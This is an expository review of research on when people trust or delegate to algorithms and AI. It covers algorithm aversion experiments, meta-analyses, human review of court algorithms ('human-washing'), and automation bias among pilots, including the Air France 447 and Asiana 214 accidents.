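People are more likely to use a model they know makes mistakes if they can change its answers slightly. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test and could choose to use a model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

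The researchers then tried smaller amounts of control with 816 people online:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

An adjustment of two percentiles can barely reduce a typical error of 17.5. People allowed to adjust forecasts by that much moved them by only 1.33 percentiles on average. They seem to have wanted some say in the result, with little concern for how much. Sunstein and Gaffe likewise include a desire for agency among the causes of algorithm aversion. The desire extends to human forecasts, since a limited right to adjust also raised the share of people willing to use another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%.

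This finding could be useful to an employer with a good model. In a third study, people who chose to make limited adjustments had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, compared with 24.5 for people who chose to rely on their own forecasts. The finding is more troubling for human oversight, because letting officials make changes too small to fix errors may be enough to make them comfortable with a system, even a bad one. The experiments did not test a bad system, so this is a guess.

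People may not judge independently even when they are fully free to disagree with a model. In the first study, one group saw the model's forecast for each student and could then enter any number. Their forecasts differed from the model's by about 8 percentiles on average, compared with nearly 19 for people who had not seen it. Seeing the model's forecast first improved accuracy here because the model was more accurate than the participants. But a reviewer who sees a score before reading the file gives a less independent check on that score.

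Many researchers treat algorithm aversion as a problem to solve. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce it and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations, and 0.55 for changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm. One method they consider promising is telling users how many other people found the algorithm useful. That could help a hospital whose staff ignore an accurate tool, but the staff can't use that number to judge whether the tool is right about a particular patient.

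### Tasks that seem to suit a machine

People's trust in algorithms also depends on the task, which neither "appreciation" nor "aversion" captures. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, report that consumers trust algorithms more for tasks they see as objective, or based on measurable facts, than for tasks they see as based on opinion or intuition. (This is a belief about the task, whereas perceived objectivity is a belief about the machine.) In a field experiment, the researchers ran Facebook advertisements offering financial or dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. Users clicked on the two financial advertisements about equally often, but clicked less on the dating advertisement when the adviser was an algorithm.

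Describing a task differently can change how objective it seems. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) describes a second pair of advertisements, both for dating advice from an algorithm. One included the claim that studies showed "objective, quantifiable data" to be the best way to choose whom to date, and more people clicked on that advertisement, although its algorithm was no better. A company selling risk scores to courts could presumably do the same by presenting a judgement about a person as a measurement.

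Differences between the studies may explain why these results seem to clash with the experiment in which people preferred an algorithm's advice about romantic attraction. Participants in that experiment were predicting a stranger's reactions on a scale from 1 to 100, whereas the Facebook users were thinking about their own love lives. The human advice in the attraction experiment also came from a few dozen anonymous study participants with no special knowledge of dating, while the Facebook users were considering a human dating adviser, who presumably has some.

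The choice of human comparator complicates most of this research. One random stranger is a low bar for an algorithm to beat. When the alternative is a doctor, it is unclear how much weight a sensible person should give either one, so preferring the doctor may not be a bias. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) set a higher bar by comparing "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" with "the average guess of 5000 other people". In three experiments with a total of about 1,500 participants, people estimated how many people were in a photograph.

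In the first experiment, labeling advice as coming from an algorithm raised the weight participants gave it by about 0.11, and by a further 0.04 on difficult pictures. In the second experiment, participants received both kinds of advice in turn, and their preference for the algorithm came almost entirely from the difficult pictures. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found either no effect of difficulty or the opposite effect. If their result holds more widely, people rely on algorithms most when they are least able to notice a mistake.

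In the third experiment, the advice for half of the pictures was twice the correct number. Participants gave this bad advice about 0.11 less weight than good advice when it came from the crowd, and more than 0.14 less when it came from the algorithm. This result counts against the idea that the algorithm label alone stops people from using their judgement, although anyone can see that a number is implausible for a photograph in front of them, and few people can judge a credit score that way.

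### What 163 studies have in common

Xin Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants to try to explain the overall pattern. They proposed that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than humans at the task and the task does not seem to need *personalization*, meaning attention to what is distinctive about the individual. According to MIT Sloan, a group of coders rated each situation on both conditions, so the ratings are not the participants' own.

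When AI seemed capable and the task seemed impersonal, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63). The preference reversed even when only one condition was missing. After removing eight outliers, Qin and colleagues found a preference for humans of 0.43 where AI seemed capable but the task seemed personal, and of 0.47 where the task seemed impersonal but AI seemed less capable. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists fraud detection among the tasks where people tend to favour AI, and therapy and job interviews among those where they resist it.

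The two conditions are a poor guide to what a particular group of people will do, because results vary widely around the averages. The researchers estimated that even when both conditions held, 80% of comparable new results would fall between a preference for humans of 0.14 and a preference for AI of 0.67.

They also suggest a possible conflict between the people who use a system and the people it is used to judge. A claimant will usually feel that their own case needs individual attention. An official with 5,000 claims to process may see a sorting task that computers are very good at. If so, the official will be more willing than the claimant to use the machine, and the official's office decides whether to buy it.

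In a supplementary analysis, thirteen coders rated how much logical reasoning each of 93 kinds of decision involves. If people turn to machines because they see them as logical, they should prefer AI most for decisions that call for logic, but they didn't. For decisions that scored high on logic and low on personalization, people slightly preferred humans, by 0.20. Most of the decisions scored high on logic, which leaves few for comparison, and a rating of a task is only an indirect measure of what people believe about machines. Still, the results fit better with people choosing the adviser they think will do the job well than with a general deference to reason.

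Several features of the studies changed the size of the preference:

- **Attitudes and behaviour.** The preference for AI was stronger in studies that measured what people thought or felt than in those that measured what they did. Surveys may therefore overstate how readily people will follow a machine.
- **Comparison.** It was stronger when each participant judged only a human or only an AI than when the same person judged both.
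- **Physical form.** It was stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, found the reverse among tourists, whose aversion grew when the AI had a body or seemed very human, so this result may not hold across settings.
- **Country.** The preference for AI was stronger in countries with low unemployment, and aversion was stronger where education and internet use were high. Differences between countries can have many causes, so these results say little about why any individual trusts a machine.

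Qin and colleagues analysed articles published between 2000 and 2022, including the 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues and the 2019 papers by Logg's and Castelo's teams. Their meta-analysis therefore partly reorganises those findings and does not independently confirm them.

### Higher stakes, longer use and language models

The label experiments exclude the effects of accuracy, workload, cost and blame, but they test situations very unlike a critical decision. In the weight-guessing experiment, a correct answer entered the participant in a draw for $10. Castelo and colleagues report that people rely less on algorithms as the consequences grow, which suggests that the label might sway people less in a courtroom, unless fear of blame offsets the difference.

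The experiments also leave out most of what an overseer does. A participant sees a picture and a number, and cannot consult records or other people. A weight of 0.5 could come from careful thought or from averaging the first guess and the advice without thinking. Bogert and colleagues found only weak evidence of how attention changes with use. People receiving algorithmic advice spent slightly less time on later pictures and became more confident in their own first guesses. The difference in time was barely statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers looked at the first picture alone, before anyone had seen advice.

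All the label experiments described here, and all the articles in the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, came out before or around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Their "algorithms" were statistical models or averages that produced a number without supporting reasons. A language model gives reasons and answers objections, which could make it more persuasive but also gives the user something to check. In the charity experiment by Maier and colleagues, people rated a chatbot as much more rational than a human adviser and then gave away about the same amount of money.

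In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people read advice that a language model had written about eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. They chose among three AI advisers, with no human alternative. One adviser agreed with the participant's values in its decision, one in its reasons and one in both. The most popular choice, at 40%, was the adviser that reasoned from the participant's values but recommended the opposite decision, so people weren't simply looking for confirmation of their view.

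Park and colleagues then described new tasks and asked participants which of the advisers, if any, they would consult, allow to draft a message for them to review, or allow to act on their behalf. Twelve percent would consult none of the advisers, while 38% would let none of them act. The tasks were imaginary and had no consequences for participants, but the gap suggests that willingness to take a machine's advice is a poor measure of willingness to let it decide.

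## Experiments on choosing a machine to make the decision

People who delegate a decision to a machine usually have to commit before they know what it will decide, so they depend more on their existing beliefs about it than people who take its advice and can still reject it. Some experimenters have had participants hand over a task of their own, while others have asked them to choose who will judge them, a choice that job applicants and defendants seldom get. Perceived objectivity ought to matter most to people facing a judgement, since they have the most to lose from a prejudiced judge.

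### Belief in the machine's accuracy

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 US adults what appeared to be a single AI assistant for three kinds of task: looking for grammar errors, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next one right. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

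The more accurate participants thought the AI was, the more often they let it answer. When the researchers considered belief in the AI and self-confidence together, an extra ten percentage points of belief went with about 21% higher odds of delegating, and an extra ten points of self-confidence with about 14% lower odds. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance, although Biswas and colleagues call belief in the AI the dominant driver. Self-doubt seems to matter nearly as much as belief in the AI. If so, an official who loses confidence through lack of practice might delegate more even if her opinion of the machine stays the same.

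Part of the belief came from attitudes people already had. Before seeing the AI do the task, participants expected it to be right about 8 percentage points more often for each extra point they scored on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation. Opinions also carried over between tasks. Participants whose faith in the AI was ten points higher than others' at the end of one task began the next with about three points more.

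The study treats any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since participants thought they were dealing with one system, and good work on one task is normally some evidence of general competence. But the inference misled them here, as it could mislead someone who trusts a chatbot's legal advice because the chatbot writes well.

These results support a link from belief to delegation. However, the researchers measured participants' beliefs and did not assign them, so something else could have influenced both belief and choice. The beliefs also concerned accuracy, not impartiality.

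### How an early belief persists

Bayes' rule gives the size of the revision that new evidence justifies. To apply it, Biswas and colleagues treated each person's starting opinion as equivalent to some number of past cases, *n*. If the current estimate of the machine's accuracy is *m*, the *t*-th answer the person observes should change that estimate by

(*f* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*)

where *f* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A larger *n* means a firmer opinion and smaller revisions.

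Suppose an official thinks a new system has an 80% chance of getting a case right, and holds this opinion as firmly as if she had watched it get eight of ten cases right. The system then gets its first real case wrong. Under Bayes' rule, her estimate should fall by 0.8/11, or 7.3 percentage points, to 72.7%. Participants in the experiment adjusted their estimates by only about half as much as they should have under the rule (47% to 52%, depending on the data included). If the official did the same, her estimate would fall to about 76.4%.

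The gap grows as evidence accumulates. If the system gets only three of its first ten cases right, the official should combine these with her ten imagined cases, eight of them correct, for 11 correct out of 20, or 55%. If she revises her estimate by only half as much, it falls to 67.5%. If she thinks she would decide 60% of cases correctly herself, the full revision would lead her to take the decisions back, but after the smaller one she keeps delegating to the system.

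Slow revision preserves distrust in the same way. An official who believes, just as firmly, that the system is right 40% of the time should raise her estimate to 65% after seeing it get nine out of ten cases right. If she revises only half as much as she should, she reaches 52.5% and keeps deciding the cases herself, although the system would probably do better.

An early belief can also persist when a person reasons correctly. If the first official's opinion had been as firm as one based on 40 cases of experience, her estimate would still be 70% after she fully revised it in response to seven errors in ten cases. Someone convinced that machines are rational might well start with an opinion that firm.

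The figure of one half depends on how the researchers estimated how firmly people held each opinion. They asked people how much a right or wrong answer would change their minds, then measured how much it did. If people overestimate their own reactions, some of the shortfall reflects poor self-knowledge. The shortfall is also hard to reconcile with Dietvorst's finding that people lose confidence in a forecasting model that outperforms them, which looks like overreaction. However, Dietvorst's team did not calculate how much confidence people should have lost.

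Participants also learned the correct answer in every round. Judges and benefits officials often never learn it, so their first opinions may last even longer.

### Choosing who divides the money

In *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) tested whether people choose algorithms because they are impartial. Participants, nearly all students, earned tokens through luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (a reasoning puzzle). The researchers then paired them and asked who should decide whether to redistribute each pair's tokens.

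One possible decision-maker was another participant, who had nothing to gain and whose only instruction was to be fair. The other was an algorithm built from a survey of 506 people about what was fair. For example, when one player had earned 100 tokens by effort and the other none, 76% of those surveyed left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with 76% probability.

In some sessions, everyone also learned which of two paintings the others preferred. Even such a trivial shared taste can lead people to favour their own group. If people chose the algorithm for its impartiality, they should have chosen it more often when the human had this information. They chose it 63.25% of the time without the information and 63.89% with it. The rate was also similar for people who stood to lose from favouritism (64.6%) and people who stood to gain (63.4%).

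Participants noticed the risk of favouritism. Those who knew about the paintings rated the decisions about a third of a point less fair on a seven-point scale. Chugunova and Luhan conclude that impartiality did not explain the preference for the algorithm. That conclusion holds for this experiment, but different tastes in paintings are a weak source of bias, and the human decision-makers showed no sign of acting on them. People who expect serious prejudice might respond differently.

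Participants may instead have chosen the algorithm because it reflected what several hundred people thought fair, whereas a single student might have odd ideas. The researchers doubt this explanation because participants' attitudes to risk were unrelated to their choice. That check is indirect, since someone could value a widely shared idea of fairness without minding risk.

People were less happy with the algorithm once they saw its decisions. They rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher for both fairness and satisfaction, after the researchers accounted for what they received from each decision. Getting the decision-maker they had asked for made no difference to their ratings.

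The algorithm was also less consistent than the humans, though consistency is something machines should do well. It handled each kind of token separately, so 13% of its decisions followed no consistent principle of fairness, compared with 3% of human decisions. These inconsistent decisions scored almost 1.4 points lower for fairness, whether a human or the algorithm made them.

Participants chose a decision-maker six times but learned the results only at the end, so their disappointment could not affect their choices. Similarly, if a public office signs a long contract for a decision system, its staff and the people it serves might dislike the results well before anyone can change the arrangement.

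### When people expect prejudice from the human

In *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, Pethig and Kroenung (2022) offered unemployed people in the US a 50-cent bonus if an evaluator rated their chances of finding work within six months above those of another participant. Each person chose whether an algorithm or a human research assistant would rate them. The researchers described the assistant as a man to some participants and as a woman to others. Among the 76 women in the final sample, 66% chose the algorithm over a male assistant and 39% chose it over a female assistant.

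The same pattern appeared in a second study, in which 164 women imagined applying for their dream job. Of these, 46% chose the algorithm over a man and 25% chose it over a woman. The evidence is a little weaker than those figures suggest, because the researchers recruited 200 more participants after the original sample showed a difference of 44% to 31%, which could easily have been chance. Adding data after seeing a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely.

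A third study measured perceived objectivity directly. Its 288 participants, all women, imagined applying for a new role at their company and said how strongly they would prefer to be assessed by an algorithm or a human resources manager. They then rated how reasonable, logical and objective they expected each to be, on an 11-point scale. Women offered a male manager rated the algorithm 0.60 points more objective than him, while those offered a female manager rated it 0.27 points less objective than her.

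People in the general surveys rated a "typical" AI as far more governed by reason than a typical person. Here, the machine's advantage was small and disappeared when the human evaluator was a woman. How objective people think a machine is seems to depend heavily on whom they compare it with. If human officials have a reputation for prejudice, people could prefer a machine even if they don't think especially highly of it.

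The statistical evidence that objectivity caused the preference is weak. The difference in objectivity ratings just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.061), and the estimate of how much of the effect passed through objectivity was distinguishable from zero only with a 94% confidence interval, slightly less strict than the usual 95%. Women also rated objectivity only after stating their preference, which leaves the same doubt about cause as in the ultimatum game. Similarly, men rated the algorithm's objectivity more favorably when comparing it with a woman than with a man, so people may simply expect more objectivity from their own sex.

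Choosing the algorithm would not necessarily have protected the women from prejudice. Pethig and Kroenung based the questionnaire in their first study on one from Austria's public employment service, which had published an algorithm that predicted lower chances of employment for women than for men with the same characteristics. A woman who chose such an algorithm to avoid a biased man could have received a lower score for being a woman, with no individual to hold responsible.

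### Majorities for human deciders

Most people prefer a human to make decisions about serious risks. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) presented ten scenarios, most involving such risks, to nationally representative samples in six countries. In every country, a strong majority wanted a human to decide.

Other surveys have found the public more evenly divided. In a survey on common decisions described in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, people chose an algorithm 52.2% of the time. Magistro surveyed 17,000 people in 16 mostly wealthy countries and found that 55.6% supported most of the reasons for governments to use algorithms and AI. That question was about policy, however, and someone can support a policy in general but want a human to decide their own case.

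| Study | Decision | Human alternative | Choices for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chugunova and Luhan | Dividing a pair's earnings | One uninvolved participant | 63% |
| Pethig and Kroenung, women choosing for a bonus | Rating chances of finding work | A man / a woman | 66% / 39% |
| Pethig and Kroenung, women imagining a job application | Assessing the application | A man / a woman | 46% / 25% |
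| Brookings | Common decisions | A human | 52% |
| Kaiser and colleagues | Ten scenarios, most with serious risks | A human | A minority |

The stakes may explain part of the variation. People favored the algorithm most when a few euros or 50 cents depended on the result, and least when they imagined serious risks. But none of these comparisons changed the stakes alone. The small-stakes choices also involved real money, and were made by students and online workers, while Kaiser and colleagues had national samples. Personalization, the condition in the meta-analysis by Qin's team, could produce the same pattern, since people may think a serious decision needs more attention to the individual.

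The evidence on framing is better because Kaiser and colleagues varied the descriptions within one study. A short account of the human's expertise raised the majority for humans by three percentage points, while one of the data behind the algorithm cut it by eleven. Giving both accounts cut it by eight. Sunstein and Reisch (2023) reported earlier findings, which they call highly preliminary, in *Do People Like Algorithms?* People were about equally divided when they knew nothing about either decision-maker, and a brief account of the algorithm's data also shifted preferences strongly towards it.

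Describing the data an algorithm uses changed more people's preferences than describing a human's expertise did, perhaps because people already assume that a human decision-maker is qualified, whereas many have never considered what an algorithm bases its decisions on. Most people still preferred a human after the eleven-point shift. Knowing what data an algorithm uses does not show that its decisions are accurate or fair, and the organisation that wants to use the algorithm usually writes the description.

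AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) describes research in which people were much more likely to choose an algorithm after hearing that it gave them a higher chance of success. They were responding to accuracy, which is sensible if the information is true. In an investment task, participants were also more willing to accept the algorithm if they could see its choices before it invested the money, apparently because they wanted a chance to check them.

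The majorities who prefer a human decision-maker may shrink as people use AI more. Kaiser and colleagues found that people with good past experiences of algorithms tended to prefer them after reading about the algorithm's data. This is a correlation, and people who already liked algorithms may have used them more and remembered the results more favorably.

### Adding a human reviewer

These majorities suggest that the public would resist giving serious decisions to machines. In courts, though, that resistance may disappear when a human makes the final decision. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 7,651 participants in total, in which people rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. In some versions a human judge decided alone, in others an algorithm did, and in a hybrid version a judge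 consulted an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. The experiments also varied whether the judge's review was thorough or brief.

People thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human judge. A hybrid of the two removed this gap overall, even when the judge barely reviewed the case.

The brief review reassured participants more than earlier experiments would suggest. In those experiments, reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that human judges seemed fairer mainly because people expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Whether the parties had been able to state their case mattered less. A judge who hardly looks at the file is not being thorough. Participants may have assumed that any judge takes care, whatever the description implied, or they may have mostly wanted a person who could answer for the decision.

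People sometimes rate a decision as fairer when a human reviews it more fully. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach described decisions about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees, with four degrees of machine involvement. Participants rated machine predictions combined with a large human role as the fairest and decisions by machine alone as the least fair. But they rated a machine with a small human role about as fair as a human deciding without a machine. An agency whose staff now decide without a machine could therefore introduce one and leave them only a small role without seeming less fair.

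This gives institutions a reason to keep human review brief. Suppose a court system handles 10,000 bail cases a year. A thorough review of half an hour per case would take judges 5,000 hours, while a brief review of one minute per case would take about 167. If the public considers both equally fair, public opinion gives the court no reason to spend the other 4,833 hours. The machine could then in effect make the decisions, even though judges would still formally decide every case.

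Chen and colleagues call this risk "human-washing", because nominal oversight can make a flawed algorithmic process seem legitimate. Their results also complicate the idea that people hand over decisions because they believe machines are rational. Participants thought the machine was less fair than a human but still accepted the hybrid, apparently because they believed a person was in charge. People who distrust machines could therefore hand over a great deal to them, provided they trust the reviewer. The experiments did not measure how carefully real judges review recommendations, but they suggest that a law requiring only a human's approval could satisfy most people without requiring anyone to check the recommendations.

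Adding a human reviewer closed the fairness gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. Two earlier versions of the research, both titled *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, describe other racial differences in their abstracts. The Tinbergen Institute version (2025), which covers about 4,800 observations, reports that Black participants also thought the algorithm less fair than the human judge, but by a smaller margin than White participants did. The University of Hong Kong version (2026), based on more than 7,400 observations, adds that Black participants gave the hybrid courts lower fairness ratings than White participants did.

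Both differences would make sense if Black participants had less confidence in human judges to begin with. Removing the judge would then reduce perceived fairness less, and putting one back would restore less of it. As with the women who preferred an algorithm to a man, how much people value human judgement would depend on how they expect that human to treat them. Lower confidence in judges does not explain why the reassurance was incomplete specifically among Black liberals, who may distrust the algorithm's recommendations as well as the judge.

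## Pilots and military officers working with automation

Putting a human in charge is reassuring only if that person checks the machine. Airline pilots have good reason to check, because they would share the consequences of a mistake. They also train for years and have instruments that can reveal a fault in the automation. Yet psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka first described automation bias in aviation, in 1996, after cockpit computers had taken over much of the navigation and fault detection.

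### A false engine-fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had professional pilots fly a simulated aircraft whose automation sometimes failed. Its displays were much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, a message announced an engine fire that didn't exist. The pilots had been reminded beforehand of five other signs of fire they could look for.

Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running. So a survey of their beliefs would have wrongly predicted that they would keep it running.

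Urgency may explain some of this, because ignoring a real fire could be disastrous. But it can't easily explain the result of a separate experiment mentioned in Aviation Today, in which 75% of crews with equipment that automatically sensed faults shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists.

Aviation Today gives four possible reasons for such errors, based partly on an interview with Skitka. People like shortcuts, make less effort on a shared task, feel less responsible for it, and defer to a computer they think is smarter than they are. Only the last reason requires a belief in machine rationality.

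Mosier and colleagues also tried making some pilots accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable made them careful.

### Students with and without an automated aid

The study of pilots could not show how often people would have missed the same problems without automation. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made that comparison in an experiment with 80 students, published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail.

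Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred on a screen. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

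| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the six events the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
| Followed the six wrong instructions | 65% | Received none |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid caused new errors but increased the total number of correct responses. Compared with students who didn't have it, students with the aid responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer of the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, an aid would reduce the number of correct responses if it failed on more than about 20% of events, although people might watch a less reliable aid more closely. The total also counts every event equally, but one missed alarm in an aircraft can matter more than many routine successes.

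The students followed about two-thirds of the aid's instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, even though all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate. A belief that the aid was nearly perfect does not explain this, because the students underestimated it. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they also underestimated how often its instructions were correct.

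Other beliefs may have mattered more. Students who thought the aid made their responses more accurate tended to follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59), as did those who thought it relieved them of responsibility (0.66). But the students reported these beliefs after the task, so some may have been explaining their behaviour. Skitka's report also contradicts itself about whether students who thought the aid was more reliable made more or fewer errors.

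### Where people look

People can follow a machine's wrong instruction in two ways, which *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a 2026 article on the ethics of these errors, calls strong and weak automation bias. In the strong form, people know of contrary evidence but follow the machine anyway. In the weak form, they follow it without consulting evidence that is easy to find. Only the strong form implies that people give the machine's instructions more weight than other evidence.

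Skitka tried to separate the two using written scenarios that put the computer's report and the gauge readings side by side. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor. For half, the computer warned of overheating while the gauges looked normal. For the other half, the gauges showed a problem while the computer reported none. The scenarios described each source as 80% or 90% reliable. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average choice was 0.04.

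The students were more likely to follow a source when it was more reliable. They also preferred whichever source called for a shutdown, especially when a mistake could release radioactivity. A similar preference for action may have affected the pilots who saw the false fire warning. Skitka concludes that automation bias comes mainly from failing to look for other evidence. The scenarios support that, but the students knew exactly how reliable each source was, so a prior belief in computers could have had little effect on their choices.

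In 2010 Raja Parasuraman, who had earlier helped define misuse and disuse of automation, and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey proposed a broader account based on attention. An operator with several tasks has to choose what to monitor. If the automation is usually right, checking it seems less useful than looking at something else. A missed check usually does no harm, so the operator learns that checking is unnecessary and checks less often, which becomes apparent only when the automation fails.

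In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, people missed more automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied, but only if they had other tasks to do at the same time. Trust plays a part, but people learn to trust a particular system from its record and don't need to believe that machines in general are rational.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the problem affects experts as well as beginners, and that neither practice nor simple instructions remove it. The results of Skitka's second student experiment were mostly consistent with this. The experiment compared three kinds of training among 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Students who were told they could check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions. Those told they must check it followed 3.31, a difference small enough to be due to chance.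 A third group, taught about automation bias and how to avoid it, followed 2.59.

Explaining the problem therefore cut commission errors by about a third. No form of training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. On the attention account, this may be because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to question, whereas nothing prompts them to look when the aid gives no alert. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor having a second crew member helped.

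### What accident reports show

Official reports on real aircraft accidents can show what a crew knew from second to second. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also changed to a mode called alternate law, which lacks some of the usual protections against a stall. A wing stalls, or loses lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The copilot who was flying said he had the controls and began to pull the nose up. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other copilot said they had lost the speeds, and then mentioned alternate law.

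When the autopilot disconnected, the crew knew almost at once that they had to fly the aircraft themselves. The second copilot noticed that they were climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. A continuous stall warning started 46 seconds after the disconnection and lasted 54 seconds, but the crew never diagnosed the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

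These events don't fit the idea of a crew trusting a machine too much to check it. The causes BEA lists include unsuitable control inputs, failure to connect the lost speed readings with the right procedure, and failure to recognise the stall. The pilot flying may have been used to protections that make a stall unlikely, but BEA doesn't list a belief in those protections among the causes. Loss of practice is another possibility. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) describes a study suggesting that relying heavily on automation can erode the thinking skills pilots need in unexpected situations.

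The stall warning's design made the crew's task harder. The warning stopped when the recorded speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, as he needed to, the speeds became valid and the warning returned. Anyone judging their actions by the warning would have concluded that pushing the nose down was a mistake.

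The crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 is better evidence of misplaced trust in automation. On 6 July 2013, the Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly and struck a seawall, killing three of the 307 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot flying had selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb. He then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a "hold" mode, in which it no longer controlled airspeed, but he expected it to maintain the speed he had selected.

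The crew could have discovered the mistake from the airspeed display, and the throttle's mode was also on the screen. At about 200 feet they realised they were too low and slow, but they did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet. The Safety Board blamed the crew's monitoring. It said the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training also contributed. The pilot's trust was based on a mistaken belief about what one system was doing at that moment, which is much narrower than a belief that computers are rational.

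Military accidents include both too much reliance and too little. In 2003 errors by the automated identification system of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that established practice had encouraged crews to default to the automated settings. That makes the organisation at least partly responsible for the reliance. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct information from their ship's combat system, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

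A list of accidents can't show which mistake is more common. Investigators examine flights because something went wrong, so the list leaves out crews who rightly trusted the automation or caught its errors. To estimate how often a belief leads to an accident, researchers would need to know how many pilots held it and landed safely. Even a complete reconstruction may leave the crew's beliefs uncertain, because investigators have to infer them from recorded speech and control movements.

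### Safer aircraft and smaller crews

Flying became much safer as cockpits became more automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that commercial air travel caused one passenger death per 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one per 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Engines, training, weather forecasting and air traffic control also improved, so automation explains only part of the change. But some automatic systems contributed directly, such as those that warn crews they are about to hit the ground.

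This record is the main argument against treating reliance on automation as a fault in itself. Removing automation from a cockpit would eliminate automation bias but might lead to more accidents.

The same record has encouraged proposals to fly airliners with one pilot at the controls during the cruise, or with only one on board. Regulators have been cautious. US rules require at least two pilots on airliners, and a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, reduced crews could not yet be shown to be as safe as two pilots. The agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not systems that replace them.

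Skitka found that pairs made as many errors as individuals. This is a better argument against assuming that a second person will catch the computer's errors than for using smaller crews. Her "co-pilots" were students who had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve while monitoring the screen. A real second pilot also shares the workload and can take over if the other falls ill.

### What people know about AI

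Horowitz and Kahn studied whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently. Their experiment, published in 2024, involved about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could change their answer.

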